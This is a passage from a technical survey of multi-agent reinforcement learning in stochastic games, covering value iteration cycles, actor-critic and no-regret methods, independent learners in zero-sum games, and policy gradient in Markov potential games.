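Zinkevich and colleagues also tested how often value iteration fails on randomly generated games. They drew each reward at random from the integers from 0 to 99, chose each next state at random, and used a discount factor of 3/4. After 1,000 sweeps, they treated the values as converged if the last two tables differed by at most 0.0001. Otherwise, they looked for a cycle of up to 100 sweeps that repeated to the same accuracy.

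The first experiment used turn-taking games with 2 to 5 states and 2 to 10 actions, and included 1,000 games for each combination. Of the games in which value iteration did not reach a stationary equilibrium, 48% had no deterministic stationary equilibrium, and the others had one. Value iteration converged to a cycle of at most 100 stages in 99.99% of games, counting a stationary equilibrium as a cycle of length one.

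In the second experiment, both players chose simultaneously between two or three actions, with 100 games of each size. Value iteration reached a stationary equilibrium less often in larger games. In 26% of the games with ten states and three actions, none of the eight update rules reached one. The utilitarian rule still reached a cyclic correlated equilibrium about 99% of the time.

The failures are therefore common, at least in games with deterministic transitions and this discount factor. Cycles are also less useful to a learner than the percentages suggest, because Q-learning, unlike value iteration, doesn't produce a clean sequence of policies to use as the cycle. In the simultaneous games, the players would also need a shared random signal.

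### Learning policies as well as values

Another response is to store the policies separately, so that the algorithm doesn't have to derive them from Q-values. Prasad and colleagues start from an optimisation problem that Jerzy Filar and Koos Vrieze formulated for two players:

minimise f(v, π) = Σᵢ Σₛ [ vᵢ(s) − Σₐ πᵢ(s, a) Qᵢ(s, a) ], subject to Qᵢ(s, a) ≤ vᵢ(s) for each of player i's actions a

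Here v is a guess of the state values, and Qᵢ(s, a) is the value of action a in state s to player i, given v and the other players' policies. The constraint requires that no action be worth more than the value v gives the state, and f adds up how far each player's policy falls short of that value. Under the constraint, f is never negative, and it is zero exactly at a stationary equilibrium. If both players in the token game choose their actions by tossing fair coins, the lowest f that any allowed v can give is 0.4.

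The problem is hard to solve because f can have local minima, points where f is still above zero but no small change lowers it. Prasad and Bhatnagar (2015) point out in *A Study of Gradient Descent Schemes for General-Sum Stochastic Games* that ordinary gradient descent may stop at one of these points. Their own gradient method reached an equilibrium in a simulated terrain-exploration game, but that doesn't rule out failure in other games.

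Prasad and colleagues designed an actor-critic algorithm, ON-SGSP, to avoid local minima. Each player runs a critic, which estimates every player's state values, and an actor, which changes the player's own policy more slowly. After each action, the critic calculates each player's error, which is the reward plus the discounted value of the next state, minus the value of the current state. The actor then changes the action's probability by an amount determined by the size of its own player's error, raising or lowering it according to the sign of the sum of all players' average errors. Each player must therefore see the others' rewards.

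Prasad and colleagues state that if all players use this algorithm, it converges to a stationary equilibrium in any finite discounted game where every state stays reachable under all policies. They concede that the policies could in principle stop at an unstable point that is not an equilibrium, so they occasionally perturb the policies to prevent this.

The token game shows a more serious problem. Suppose player 1 always sends and player 2 always keeps. Player 2 could gain 0.5 by sending, so this is not an equilibrium, and according to the proof the learners should move away from it. But player 1 would lose 5.25 if player 2 sent. The errors add up to −4.75, so the actor makes player 2 even less likely to send, and the learners stay where they are. They also move towards this point if they start by choosing each action with probability one half. The token game violates the assumption that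 every state stays reachable, because a player can keep the token forever. But if the token went to the wrong player once in every hundred rounds, the assumption would hold and the total would still be about −4.7. The proof overlooks that an action can be good for the player who takes it but bad for the players as a group.

The experiments did not reveal this problem. In a one-state game with three actions per player and two equilibria, ON-SGSP reached an equilibrium in all 100 runs, compared with 60 for Friend-Q and 5 for Nash-Q. In the larger test, which had 810,000 states, two agents on a grid tried to stay close together. ON-SGSP brought them within a 4 × 4 area after about 20 million steps, while Nash-Q had only brought them within an 8 × 8 area after 50 million. ON-SGSP took 42 minutes to complete 50 million steps, and Nash-Q took nearly 50 hours. But both agents received the same reward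 in this test, so their interests never conflicted.

Pérolat, Strub and colleagues (2016), in *Learning Nash Equilibrium for General-Sum Markov Games from Batch Data*, also store values and policies separately, but learn from a fixed set of recorded play. They minimise two errors for each player: the gap between the estimated values and the values of the current policies, and the gap between the estimated values and those of a best response. If both are zero, the policies are an equilibrium. If both are small, the gains from deviating are small on average over players and states, though a player could still gain a lot in a rarely visited state. Their theorem doesn't guarantee that the algorithm will make the errors small, because this minimisation problem can also have local minima. In their tests on randomly generated turn-taking games, a neural network did learn equilibria.

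Chen and Li (2022), in *Decentralized Policy Gradient for Nash Equilibria Learning of General-sum Stochastic Games*, propose a method that needs no information about the other players' actions or rewards. Each player updates its policy by following an estimate of the gradient of its own reward. They prove that a weighted average of the players' possible gains from deviating tends to zero during learning, which allows occasional bad policies even late in training. The proof requires a solution to a Minty variational inequality, which is a set of policies, one for each player, such that the players' combined gradient steps never point away from it, whatever policies they currently use. The token game has no such set if play starts in state 1 and the players adjust their sending probabilities directly. Near the equilibrium, the gradients circle around it, and because player 1's gradient is about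 2.25 times as strong as player 2's, some of the combined steps point outwards.

### No-regret learning

*Combining No-regret and Q-learning* (Kash, Sullins and Hofmann, 2020) tests a different approach, local no-regret learning, on the token game. The algorithm gives each player a separate learner in each state. After every sweep, each learner receives the Q-values of its actions under the players' current policies and adjusts its probabilities so that its average regret approaches zero. The policy thus depends on the whole history of Q-values, not just the latest ones.

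With all six no-regret rules tested, the average Q-values approached the equilibrium Q-values, but player 1's average probability of sending reached the correct 2/3 with only two of them. With the other four, it settled on different averages while the current policies kept cycling. These four cases show the impossibility result in practice, with wrong policies despite correct Q-values.

The two successful rules also converged in the last iterate. One was a new variant of regret matching that adds up only the positive regrets from each round. The other was optimistic multiplicative weights, which favours actions with high past rewards and gives extra weight to the most recent reward. Counting that reward twice, as the standard version does, was not enough here, but counting it three or more times worked.

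Kash and colleagues do not prove that either rule converges in stochastic games. Their theorems cover single-agent problems and settings where rewards change but transitions do not, such as repeated one-shot games. Their learners also know the rules of the game and see each other's current policies. Both rules still converged in 100 runs each when the learners updated only the states reached in play and took a random action with 10% probability.

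## Independent learners in zero-sum games

In each round, an independent learner observes the current state, its own action and its own reward. It does not see the opponent's actions, rewards or policy, and it may not know that it has an opponent. Yorulmaz, Aydın and Başar (2026), in *Independent Reinforcement Learning in Discounted Markov Games*, call learning under these limits radically uncoupled and also rule out communication and shared random numbers.

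Independent learners need little memory. In Littman's soccer game, an independent learner's table has one entry for each pair of state and own action, at most 3,800 in total. The table would be no larger with ten players and the same states, whereas Nash-Q's tables grow exponentially with the number of players. Zero-sum games are the natural place to start because all their equilibria have the same value, so the learners don't have to choose among them.

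### Why the single-agent proof fails

Suppose player 2 chooses action b in state s with probability y(b | s). Player 1 then faces a decision problem whose rewards and transitions are averages over player 2's choices:

r̄(s, a) = Σ_b y(b | s) r(s, a, b)  and  P̄(s′ | s, a) = Σ_b y(b | s) P(s′ | s, a, b)

Player 1's local Q-value for an action is that action's Q-value in this averaged problem. The rewards and transitions both depend on y. In the one-state game used earlier to illustrate Shapley's iteration, if player 2 plays Left 80% of the time, Up earns player 1 2.2 on average and Down earns −0.6, and the game continues after Down 80% of the time. If player 2 plays Left 20% of the time, Up earns −0.2 on average and Down earns 0.6, and the game continues after Down 20% of the time.

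The convergence proof for Q-learning relies on every sample moving the table, on average, towards the same fixed point. When player 2 is also learning, this fixed point shifts slightly each time player 2's policy changes. Decreasing step sizes make this worse. With a step size of 1/k at the k-th visit, an entry is a plain average of all its samples, so samples from policies the opponent abandoned long ago count as much as recent ones. Player 2 also responds to player 1's changes, so player 1's own learning shifts the fixed point. Minimax-Q avoids the problem by recording the opponent's action with each sample, which an independent learner cannot do.

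### Cycling in matching pennies

Matching pennies has a single state, so there is no future value to estimate, and independent learning still fails. Player 1 wins 1 if the two coins match and loses 1 if they differ. Let x and y be the probabilities that players 1 and 2 play heads. Player 1's expected payoff is (2x − 1)(2y − 1), and player 2's is the negative of this. If each player moves its probability in the direction that raises its own payoff, with step size η, the updates are

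x ← x + 4η (y − ½)  and  y ← y − 4η (x − ½)

The equilibrium is x = y = ½. Squaring and adding the two updates shows that each step multiplies the squared distance from equilibrium by 1 + 16η². For η = 0.05 this is 1.04, so the distance grows by about 2% per step and doubles in about 35 steps. The policies also turn about 11 degrees around the equilibrium per step, completing a circle about every 32 steps. Starting from x = 0.6 and y = 0.5, they spiral outwards until, after 86 steps, player 2 plays heads every time. They then keep circling, held in by the limits of 0 and 1.

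A smaller step size only slows the spiral. If the step sizes decrease in the way Q-learning requires, the distance from equilibrium grows by a finite total amount, but it never falls below its starting value and the policies never stop circling.

The average of the policies over many cycles approaches the equilibrium. Daskalakis, Foster and Golowich, in *Independent Policy Gradient Methods for Competitive Reinforcement Learning*, point out that this convergence depends on a convexity property of one-shot games. In a stochastic game, a player's value is not a convex function of its policy, so the average of good policies may be a bad policy.

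### Learning fast when losing

Bowling and Veloso's WoLF rule ("win or learn fast") uses a small step size when a player is winning and a large one when it is losing. A player is winning if its current policy earns more against the opponent's current policy than its equilibrium policy would.

In matching pennies the equilibrium policy always earns 0, so player 1 is winning when its payoff is positive, and player 2 is winning otherwise. The winning player takes small steps and the losing player takes large ones, so their policies spiral inwards instead of circling the equilibrium. If steps are very small, each quarter-turn multiplies the distance from equilibrium by the square root of the ratio of the winning to the losing step size. With a ratio of 1 to 4, the distance halves every quarter-turn. With step sizes of 0.0125 and 0.05, outward drift offsets part of this gain, and the distance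 falls to roughly 54% over a quarter-turn of about 16 steps.

The proof for two-player, two-action games requires each player to know its equilibrium policy and the other player's probabilities, and an independent learner knows neither. Bowling and Veloso's practical version instead compares the learner's current policy with its average past policy. It gave encouraging results on larger games, including a grid version of soccer, but it has no proof.

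### Smoothed best responses

Another remedy is to make the learners respond less sharply. A smoothed best response plays every action with some probability, and plays better actions more often:

σ(a) = exp(q(a)/τ) / Σ_b exp(q(b)/τ)

q(a) is the estimated payoff of action a, and τ is a temperature. Play is nearly uniform when τ is high and nearly a pure best response when τ is low. The formula also exactly solves a modified problem in which the player maximises its expected payoff plus τ times the entropy of its policy, −Σ σ(a) log σ(a). Entropy measures randomness, so the added term rewards unpredictable play.

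Suppose that in matching pennies each player moves a fraction β of the way towards its smoothed best response, with temperature τ, at every step. Near the equilibrium, each step multiplies the distance to it by √((1 − β)² + β²/τ²). With β = 0.05 and τ = 0.5, the distance shrinks by about 4.5% per step. With the same β and τ = 0.1, it grows by about 7%, because the responses are too sharp for steps of that size. For the distance to shrink at τ = 0.1, β would have to be below 0.0198.

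The entropy bonus introduces bias. The learners approach the equilibrium of the game with the bonus, known as the Nash distribution or quantal response equilibrium, which usually differs from the equilibrium of the original game. In matching pennies the two coincide by symmetry. The table shows the bias in the one-shot game whose payoffs to player 1 are 3 and −1 for Up, and −1 and 1 for Down. The last column is the duality gap, the sum of what the two players could gain by deviating.

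| Temperature | Player 1's probability of Up | Player 2's probability of Left | Duality gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.466 | 0.311 | 0.311 |
| 0.1 | 0.346 | 0.323 | 0.046 |
| 0.01 | 0.334 | 0.332 | 0.005 |
| Equilibrium | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0 |

A low temperature therefore gives a better answer, but it also slows learning, because an independent learner discovers what an action earns only by playing it. In *A Finite-Sample Analysis of Payoff-Based Independent Learning in Zero-Sum Stochastic Games*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues show that in one-shot games, the learners' expected distance from the Nash distribution, measured by the gap of the entropy-adjusted game, is at most proportional to 1/t after t rounds. But the constant in this bound grows exponentially in 1/τ. With two actions and payoffs between −1 and 1, the analysis guarantees only that each action has a probability of at least 1/(e^(2/τ)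 + 1), which is 12% at a temperature of 1 but about one in 485 million at 0.1. Since a gap of ε in the original game requires a temperature of order ε, the number of rounds in the bound is exponential in 1/ε.

### Fast Q-values and slow state values

With several states, a learner has to cope with a changing opponent and changing estimates of the future at the same time. In 2021, Sayin, Zhang and colleagues, in *Decentralized Q-Learning in Zero-sum Markov Games*, separated the two by updating them at different speeds. Each player keeps a local Q-value q(s, a) for each of its own actions and a separate value v(s) for each state. On the n-th visit to state s, the player does the following:

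1. It computes its smoothed best response π(· | s) to the values q(s, ·), with temperature τₙ.
2. It plays an action a drawn from π(· | s).
3. It moves the state value slowly: v(s) ← v(s) + βₙ [ Σ_b π(b | s) q(s, b) − v(s) ].
4. When it has received reward r and reached state s′, it moves the local Q-value quickly: q(s, a) ← q(s, a) + min(1, αₙ/π(a | s)) [ r + γ v(s′) − q(s, a) ].

Ordinary Q-learning would use the largest Q-value at s′ in place of v(s′). Dividing the step size by π(a | s) compensates for actions that the player rarely tries. An action with probability 1% gets a step 100 times larger when the player chooses it, so all estimates at a state move at the same average speed.

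If the state values were fixed, the players would be playing a fixed one-shot game at each state, with payoffs r + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a, b) v(s′). Smoothed best responses converge in a fixed zero-sum game. The state values then drift towards the values of these stage games. Shapley's value iteration makes the same update in one step, and because it is a contraction, the state values converge to the equilibrium values. However, each player maintains its own v, so the two players' values need not sum to zero, and the stage games need not be exactly zero-sum during learning. Much of the proof is devoted to showing that this sum converges to zero.

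The theorem requires βₙ/αₙ to tend to zero, along with some technical conditions. Sayin and colleagues used αₙ = n^(−0.9) and βₙ = 1/n in their simulations. With these choices the ratio falls slowly, and αₙ is still only about four times as large as βₙ after a million visits.

The other assumptions come in two versions, which lead to different conclusions:

- Some sequence of actions leads from any state to any other, and the temperature falls to a positive limit ε. The state values then end up within a fixed distance of the equilibrium values. The distance is proportional to ε and grows quickly with the discount factor. The factor multiplying ε log(AB), where A and B are the numbers of actions, is at least 15 at a discount factor of 0.6 and at least 210 at 0.9.
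- Every state stays reachable whatever the players do, and the temperature falls to zero slowly enough. The state values then converge exactly.

In both cases convergence holds with probability 1, but without a guaranteed rate. In the second case the temperature must fall extremely slowly. In Sayin and colleagues' simulation under this assumption, with five states, three actions and a discount factor of 0.6, the temperature began at 0.07 and would still be about 0.066 after a million visits to a state. The value estimates converged to the equilibrium values in 20 runs, but most of the remaining bias would have taken astronomically long to disappear.

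The theorem also shows that a weighted average of each player's past policies approaches an equilibrium policy. It does not cover the players' current policies, which may still cycle, as Cai, Wei and colleagues (2023) note in *Uncoupled and Convergent Learning in Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games with Bandit Feedback*.

### Players who learn at different speeds

Sayin and colleagues have both players follow the same learning schedule. A year earlier, Daskalakis and colleagues had one player learn much faster than the other. In that earlier method, the players don't estimate values. Each uses a policy gradient method to adjust its action probabilities directly, based on complete plays of a game that stops after each round with at least a fixed probability ζ.

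Player 1 tries to minimise the total reward R of an episode, and player 2 tries to maximise it. After each episode, the players update their policy parameters:

x ← Proj[ x − η_x R Σₜ ∇ log π_x(aₜ | sₜ) ]  and  y ← Proj[ y + η_y R Σₜ ∇ log π_y(bₜ | sₜ) ]

The sum runs over the rounds of the episode, and Proj maps the result to the nearest valid set of probabilities. Each update raises or lowers the probability of the actions the player took, depending on how the episode went, and on average follows the gradient of the player's value. The players also mix in a little uniform play to keep rare actions from making the estimates too noisy.

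To reach an error of ε, player 1's step size must be of order ε^10.5 and player 2's of order ε^6. For ε = 0.1, ignoring constants, player 2's steps are about 30,000 times as large as player 1's. Player 2 therefore stays close to a best response, and player 1 in effect minimises its worst-case loss.

In matching pennies, for example, suppose the players follow exact gradients with step sizes of 0.0005 for player 1 and 0.05 for player 2. Player 2 keeps swinging between always heads and always tails. Player 1 moves too slowly to follow, and its probability of heads settles between about 0.45 and 0.55. An opponent could then gain very little by exploiting player 1 but could often exploit player 2 easily.

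The theorem has the same asymmetry. The average exploitability of player 1's policies over N episodes is at most ε in expectation, where N is polynomial in 1/ε, the size of the game, 1/ζ and a measure of how hard some states are to reach. A policy picked at random from these is therefore good in expectation, but the theorem gives no guarantee for player 1's final policy or for player 2. To get a good policy for player 2, the players can run the method again with their roles swapped.

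The proof relies on gradient dominance. If one player's policy is fixed, the other player has no bad local optima, so a policy whose gradient is nearly zero is nearly a best response. The idea that one player should move faster is older, and Daskalakis and colleagues cite a 1990 result by Anne Condon for games in which only one player chooses in each state. In these games, players who both keep switching to best responses can cycle even if they know the Q-values exactly, but they converge if one computes a best response while the other improves its policy more gradually.

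The players have to agree beforehand which of them will learn more slowly. Daskalakis and colleagues left open whether players learning at the same speed could converge using a look-ahead method called extragradient. Each player takes a trial step, computes the gradient there, and then applies that gradient from its original position. In matching pennies with η = 0.05, the distance from equilibrium then shrinks by 2% per step instead of growing by 2%. The method also converged in their simulated stochastic games, including games that violate the Minty condition, on which existing proofs rely. But both players must play their trial policies at the same time to measure the gradient, which also requires coordination.

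### Convergence of the policies in use

Since 2023, researchers have proved rates for the current policies themselves, with both players learning at the same speed. Chen and colleagues combined smoothed best responses with value iteration. Their players hold the state values fixed for K rounds while they learn the resulting stage games, then update the values, and repeat this T times. The expected duality gap of the final policies is bounded by four terms:

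- an error from value iteration, which shrinks geometrically in T;
- an error from the starting point of each block, which shrinks geometrically in K;
- sampling noise, which depends on the step size;
- a smoothing bias proportional to τ/(1 − γ)².

The analysis makes only the mild assumption that the Markov chain over states is irreducible and aperiodic under at least one pair of policies. However, the number of samples needed still grows exponentially in 1/τ, as it does in one-shot games.

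Cai and colleagues avoided the exponential cost by adding entropy to a method designed for adversarial environments. In a one-shot game, player 1 updates its policy using an estimated loss for each action:

g(a) = 1[a was played] × loss / (x(a) + βₜ) + εₜ ln x(a)

The first part estimates the action's loss from a single sample. The second part is very negative for a very unlikely action, which lowers the action's estimated loss and pulls the policy back towards uniform play. The weight εₜ shrinks as t^(−1/8), and with high probability the duality gap shrinks at the same rate, up to logarithmic factors.

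For stochastic games the rate is t^(−1/(9+ν)) for any ν > 0, if the expected time to get from any state to any other is bounded under every pair of stationary policies. This hitting-time assumption is restrictive. Littman's soccer game violates it, because two players who both stand still never leave their squares. Without the assumption, Cai and colleagues bound a weaker quantity, the average over visited states of how far the policies are from solving the stage games at the true equilibrium Q-values. This average falls as t^(−1/10), but it gives no guarantee for states that play rarely reaches.

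These rates are slow. At t^(−1/9), halving the gap takes 512 times as many rounds. *The Harder Path* (Fiegel, Menard and colleagues, 2025) showed that some of this slowness is unavoidable. The paper constructs pairs of two-by-two games that differ by a small amount ε. Player 2's equilibrium policy is to play each action with probability 1/2 in both games, but player 1's equilibrium policy differs between them, so player 1 has to find out which game it is in. When player 2 plays its equilibrium policy, both of player 1's actions earn the same on average in either game, so player 1 learns nothing about which one it is playing.

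If player 2's probability differs from that of a fair coin by δ, the payoffs in the two games differ by an amount proportional to δε, and telling the games apart takes about 1/(δε)² rounds. If player 2 could explore freely, δ could stay large, and reaching an error of ε would take about 1/ε² rounds. But last-iterate convergence requires player 2's policy to approach the fair coin as well. If δ shrinks in proportion to ε, the number of rounds rises to about 1/ε⁴, so the error after t rounds is of order t^(−1/4).

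This is the best possible rate for the root-mean-square gap when players cannot see each other's actions. For the average gap, the best possible rate is t^(−1/3). The average of past policies can converge faster, at t^(−1/2). If players see each other's actions, they can estimate the whole payoff table. For this case, *Near-Optimal Last-Iterate Convergence for Zero-Sum Games...* (Hait, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an algorithm whose current policies also converge at t^(−1/2) in one-shot games.

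Zhang (2026), in *Fast Last-Iterate Convergence in Zero-Sum Markov Games with Bandit Feedback*, achieved a last-iterate convergence rate of t^(−1/4) in stochastic games under the same hitting-time assumption as Cai and colleagues. The earlier method used a single value estimate both to average out noise and to define the stage games. This estimate had to change slowly to keep the stage games stable, which slowed the averaging. Zhang uses two estimates for each state. The fast one, z, is a moving average of the reward plus the discounted value of the next state, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The slow one, w, defines the stage games and moves towards z by a limited amount each time play has visited every state. A penalty on small probabilities keeps the policies' action probabilities away from zero, and its strength τ falls more slowly when z and w differ.

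Reaching strength τ takes a number of such full tours of the states proportional to 1/τ⁴, and the gap is proportional to τ, which gives the rate. The full bound is of order

(A + B)(L + 1)^(1/4) / [ (1 − γ)^(9/4) (t + 1)^(1/4) ]

where L is the bound on the hitting time. With high probability it holds in every round at once, and the players don't need to know L. Halving the gap now takes 16 times as many rounds instead of more than 512. The bound is still far from practical. In a game with 760 states, L must be at least 759. With five actions each and a discount factor of 0.9, rewards between 0 and 1 limit the gap to 10 whatever the players do, and the bound does not fall below 10 until about 760 billion rounds, even without its constants and logarithmic factors.

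### Actor-dual-critic dynamics

*Actor-Dual-Critic Dynamics for Zero-sum and Identical-Interest Stochastic Games* uses three speeds within each learner. After playing action a in state s, receiving reward r and reaching s′, a learner makes these updates:

- **Fast critic:** q(s, a) ← q(s, a) + λₖ [ r + γ v(s′) − q(s, a) ] / π(a | s)
- **Actor:** π(s) ← π(s) + αₖ [ br(s) − π(s) ], in every state
- **Slow critic:** v(s) ← v(s) + βₖ [ Σ_b π(b | s) q(s, b) − v(s) ], in every state

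Here br(s) is the action with the highest local Q-value with probability 1−ε, and a uniformly random action with probability ε. In the experiments the three step sizes fell as k^(−0.60), k^(−0.95) and 1/k.

The critics resemble the local Q-values and state values of Sayin and colleagues. The main difference is the actor. In the earlier method, players play their smoothed best responses directly, and only an average of these provably converges. Here each player's policy is a running average of best responses. In matching pennies, the best responses flip between heads and tails, but the average settles near an equal mix of the two. The theorem can therefore cover the policies the players actually use.

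The final gap is at most 2εR/(1 − γ)², where R is the largest reward in absolute value. This approach also avoids the exponential slowdown caused by low temperatures. With three actions and ε = 0.002, a player tries each action at least once every 1,500 visits on average, however low its estimated value.

The same dynamics converge in identical-interest (team) games with any number of players. These games can have several equilibria with different values, and value iteration need not be a contraction, so the zero-sum proof doesn't carry over. The proof for team games instead shows that the value estimates can only rise, apart from errors that die out. The current policy already explores at least as much as br(s), so moving towards br(s) never lowers the expected payoff according to the player's own estimates. A smoothed best response lacks this property. Since the value estimates are bounded,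 they converge. The stage games are then essentially fixed, and best responses lead to an equilibrium of each, though not necessarily the best one.

Both theorems assume that every state can follow every other state after any joint action. This is stronger than the reachability condition of Sayin and colleagues, and few board or grid games satisfy it. Neither theorem gives a convergence rate. In simulations with three states, three actions per player and a discount factor of 0.8, the average gap fell below the bound of 0.1 over 10 million steps in both a two-player zero-sum game and a three-player identical-interest game. Earlier methods designed for one kind of game gave similar results.

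### What the players must have in common

All these convergence theorems assume that both players run the same algorithm, and some require more agreement than the word "independent" suggests.

| Method | What approaches equilibrium | Speed | What the players must share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sayin and colleagues | State values and average policies | No rate | The rule and its step sizes |
| Daskalakis and colleagues | The slow player's policies, on average | Polynomial in 1/ε | The rule, and an agreement on who is slow |
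| Chen and colleagues | Final policies, in expectation | Exponential in 1/ε | The rule, its step sizes and the length of the blocks |
| Cai and colleagues | Current policies | t^(−1/(9+ν)) | The rule and its step sizes |
| Zhang | Current policies | t^(−1/4) | The rule, starting estimates and both action counts |
| Actor-dual-critic | Current policies, up to a bias | No rate | The rule and its three step sizes |

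Zhang's players never communicate, but they compute identical estimates of z, w and τ throughout because they start from the same numbers, see the same states and know that one player's reward is the negative of the other's. One of the algorithms that Fiegel and colleagues use to match their lower bound needs more coordination, because its players must explore in the same rounds. They arrange this with a random number drawn before play starts.

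If the opponent runs a different algorithm but its policy converges, the methods of Sayin and colleagues, Chen and colleagues, and Zhang still lead the learner to a best response, exactly or up to a smoothing bias. Cai and colleagues note that this follows from convergence for any algorithm that ignores the opponent. A learner facing a fixed policy receives the same observations as in a game where the opponent has only one action, and the learner's equilibrium policies in that game are best responses. These theorems don't cover two different learners, such as a policy gradient player against a Q-learner, when neither policy has to converge.

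## Independent learners in games with a common potential

In matching pennies, two players who follow their own gradients circle the equilibrium, because a step that helps one hurts the other. Some other games have a potential, a single function that rises whenever a player gains by changing their own strategy. In these games, independent learners who follow their own gradients reach a Nash equilibrium with any number of players, though it may be a poor one. They don't need two learning speeds or entropy bonuses.

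### Markov potential games

Leonardos, Overman and colleagues (2021), in *Global Convergence of Multi-Agent Policy Gradient in Markov Potential Games*, define a Markov potential game as a stochastic game that has a function Φ, the potential, with the following property. If player i changes its policy from πᵢ to πᵢ′ while the others keep theirs, written π₋ᵢ, then from every state s

Vᵢ(s; πᵢ′, π₋ᵢ) − Vᵢ(s; πᵢ, π₋ᵢ) = Φ(s; πᵢ′, π₋ᵢ) − Φ(s; πᵢ, π₋ᵢ)

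When one player changes its policy and the others keep theirs, its gain equals the change in the potential Φ. Equivalently, player i's value is Φ(s; π) + Uᵢ(s; π₋ᵢ), where Uᵢ can differ between players but does not depend on player i's own policy.

Team games are the simplest case. The players' common value is itself the potential, and the second term is zero.

Players in a potential game can also have conflicting interests. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, the potential of a single round is 0 when both cooperate, 2 when one defects and 3 when both defect. The first defector gains 2 (from 3 to 5) and the second gains 1 (from 0 to 1), matching the changes in the potential, as the definition requires. The potential is highest where the players' total payoff is lowest, so it does not measure their welfare. Matching pennies has no potential. If the players take turns switching to the winning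 side, each switch gains the switching player 2, and four switches bring them back to where they started. A potential would therefore have to rise by 8 and end at its starting value, which is impossible.

Every finite Markov potential game has an equilibrium in deterministic policies. To find one, the players can start from any deterministic policies and take turns switching to a deterministic best response whenever it improves on their current policy. Each switch raises the potential in at least one state and lowers it in none, so no combination of policies recurs. There are finitely many combinations, so the switching stops, and it can only stop at an equilibrium. The token game has no deterministic equilibrium, so it is not a Markov potential game.

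### A potential in every state is not enough

A stochastic game may have no potential even if the rewards in each state have one. Leonardos and colleagues show this with a game of two states and two players. Player A receives 2 in every round spent in state 0, and player B receives 2 in every round spent in state 1, whatever they do. The rewards in each state trivially have a potential, because neither player can gain within a round by changing actions. But the actions determine the next state. Each player chooses 0 or 1, and the state stays the same if the choices match and switches if they differ.

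In state 0, the players are in effect playing matching pennies over which state comes next. Player A wants their choices to match and player B wants them to differ, so for any pair of deterministic choices, one player would gain by switching. The game therefore has no deterministic equilibrium and cannot be a Markov potential game.

Shared preferences over states do not guarantee an exact potential either. In a second example, two players stay in a coordination game only while both choose a particular action. Each player's policy therefore affects how long the game lasts, which scales a part of the player's value that would have to be independent of that policy for an exact potential to exist. The game still has an ordinal potential, which rises whenever a player gains by changing its policy, but not necessarily by the same amount.

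A stochastic game has a potential if the rewards in every state have one and the players' actions do not affect the transitions. Neither condition is necessary. Leonardos and colleagues also construct a Markov potential game with a zero-sum state. In the next round, each player receives the other's reward from that state, adjusted for discounting, so both players earn the same discounted total over the two rounds.

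### Why independent gradient steps work

In independent policy gradient, every player updates its own action probabilities at the same time:

πᵢ ← Proj[ πᵢ + η ∇ᵢ Vᵢ(π) ]

Here ∇ᵢ is the gradient with respect to player i's probabilities, and η and Proj are the step size and projection from the zero-sum case. In a Markov potential game, Vᵢ and Φ differ only by a term that player i's policy does not affect, so ∇ᵢVᵢ = ∇ᵢΦ. The players' updates therefore together make one gradient step on Φ, although no player knows Φ or sees the others' rewards.

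Suppose both players in a coin game win 1 if their coins match and lose 1 if they differ. With x and y as their probabilities of heads, the updates are

x ← x + 4η (y − ½)  and  y ← y + 4η (x − ½)

The update rule differs from the one for matching pennies in only one sign. Each step multiplies x + y − 1 by 1 + 4η and x − y by 1 − 4η, so the players move toward the same action. With η = 0.05, starting from x = 0.6 and y = 0.5, both play heads with probability 1 after 13 steps.

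The steps must be small because the players move simultaneously. If η = 0.5 and one player starts with heads and the other with tails, both switch sides in every round and never match. Leonardos and colleagues use a known bound on how fast the potential's gradient can change to find a step size at which every joint step raises the potential. Since the potential is bounded, the steps eventually become short.

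Short steps could also mean that the players are stuck at a point that is not a Nash equilibrium. The gradient dominance property used for zero-sum games rules this out, because if no small change to its own policy helps a player, no large change does either. A point where no player can improve locally is therefore a Nash equilibrium, but it need not maximise the potential. In the coin game, x = y = ½ is an equilibrium with value 0, and players who start exactly there stay there.

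### Rates and the constants behind them

With exact gradients, Leonardos and colleagues prove that some set of policies among the first

T = 16 n γ D² S A Φmax / [ (1 − γ)⁵ ε² ]

is an ε-approximate equilibrium. Here n is the number of players, S the number of states, A the largest number of actions of any player, and Φmax a bound on the potential. Halving ε takes four times as many iterations. The factor (1 − γ)⁵ can matter far more, since raising the discount factor from 0.9 to 0.99 multiplies the bound by about 100,000.

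The distribution mismatch coefficient D is the largest ratio, over all states and policies, of the discounted share of time a policy spends in a state to the probability that play starts there. If play starts uniformly over 760 states and some policy spends nearly all its time in one of them, D is close to 760 and D² is over 500,000. If play never starts in some reachable state, D is infinite.

Players who estimate gradients from sampled episodes need a number of iterations proportional to 1/ε⁶, so halving ε requires 64 times as many iterations. They also sometimes choose actions at random, as in the zero-sum method of Daskalakis and colleagues.

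Leonardos and colleagues tested the method with eight players choosing among four locations, where each location gives a higher reward when more players choose it. If more than four players choose the same location, the game moves to a second state with lower rewards, and it returns only when the players spread out evenly. In all ten runs, the players learned to split between the two best locations and to spread out in the second state. The experiment used a step size of 0.0001, and a step size of 0.001 did not converge reliably. With a discount factor of 0.99, the theorem's step size is about 0.000000016. Even with D, Φmax and ε all set to 1, the bound for a game of this size is about 10 trillion iterations.

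Ding, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Independent Policy Gradient for Large-Scale Markov Potential Games*, removed the explicit dependence on the number of states from the bound, which still grows as 1/ε². The ordinary gradient weights each state by how often play visits it, so players learn slowly in rare states. They drop this weight, and each player adds η times its averaged Q-values to its action probabilities in every state before projecting. For games with too many states to store in a table, they represent Q-values as weighted sums of features and need about 1/ε⁵ samples. They also prove that an optimistic gradient method converges both in two-player zero-sum games and in games with identical rewards. As with actor-dual-critic dynamics, the players don't need to know which kind of game they are in.

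Natural policy gradient multiplies each action's probability by an exponential function of its Q-value and then rescales the probabilities. *High-Probability Nash Regret for Decentralized Learning in Markov α-Potential Games* (Etesami, 2026) reviews the results for this method. Fox and colleagues proved that the current policies converge in Markov potential games, but gave no rate. Sun and colleagues reduced the number of iterations to order 1/ε, assuming exact policy evaluation and a gap between the best action and the others.

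### Q-learning in long phases

Arslan and Yüksel (2015), in *Decentralized Q-Learning for Stochastic Teams and Games*, address the moving target of independent Q-learning directly, by making the players stop moving. Each player does the following:

1. It chooses a deterministic policy and keeps it for a phase of T rounds, except that with a small probability ρ in each round it plays a random action.
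2. During the phase it runs ordinary Q-learning on its own actions and rewards.
3. At the end, it lists the policies that choose an action within a tolerance δ of the best Q-value in every state.
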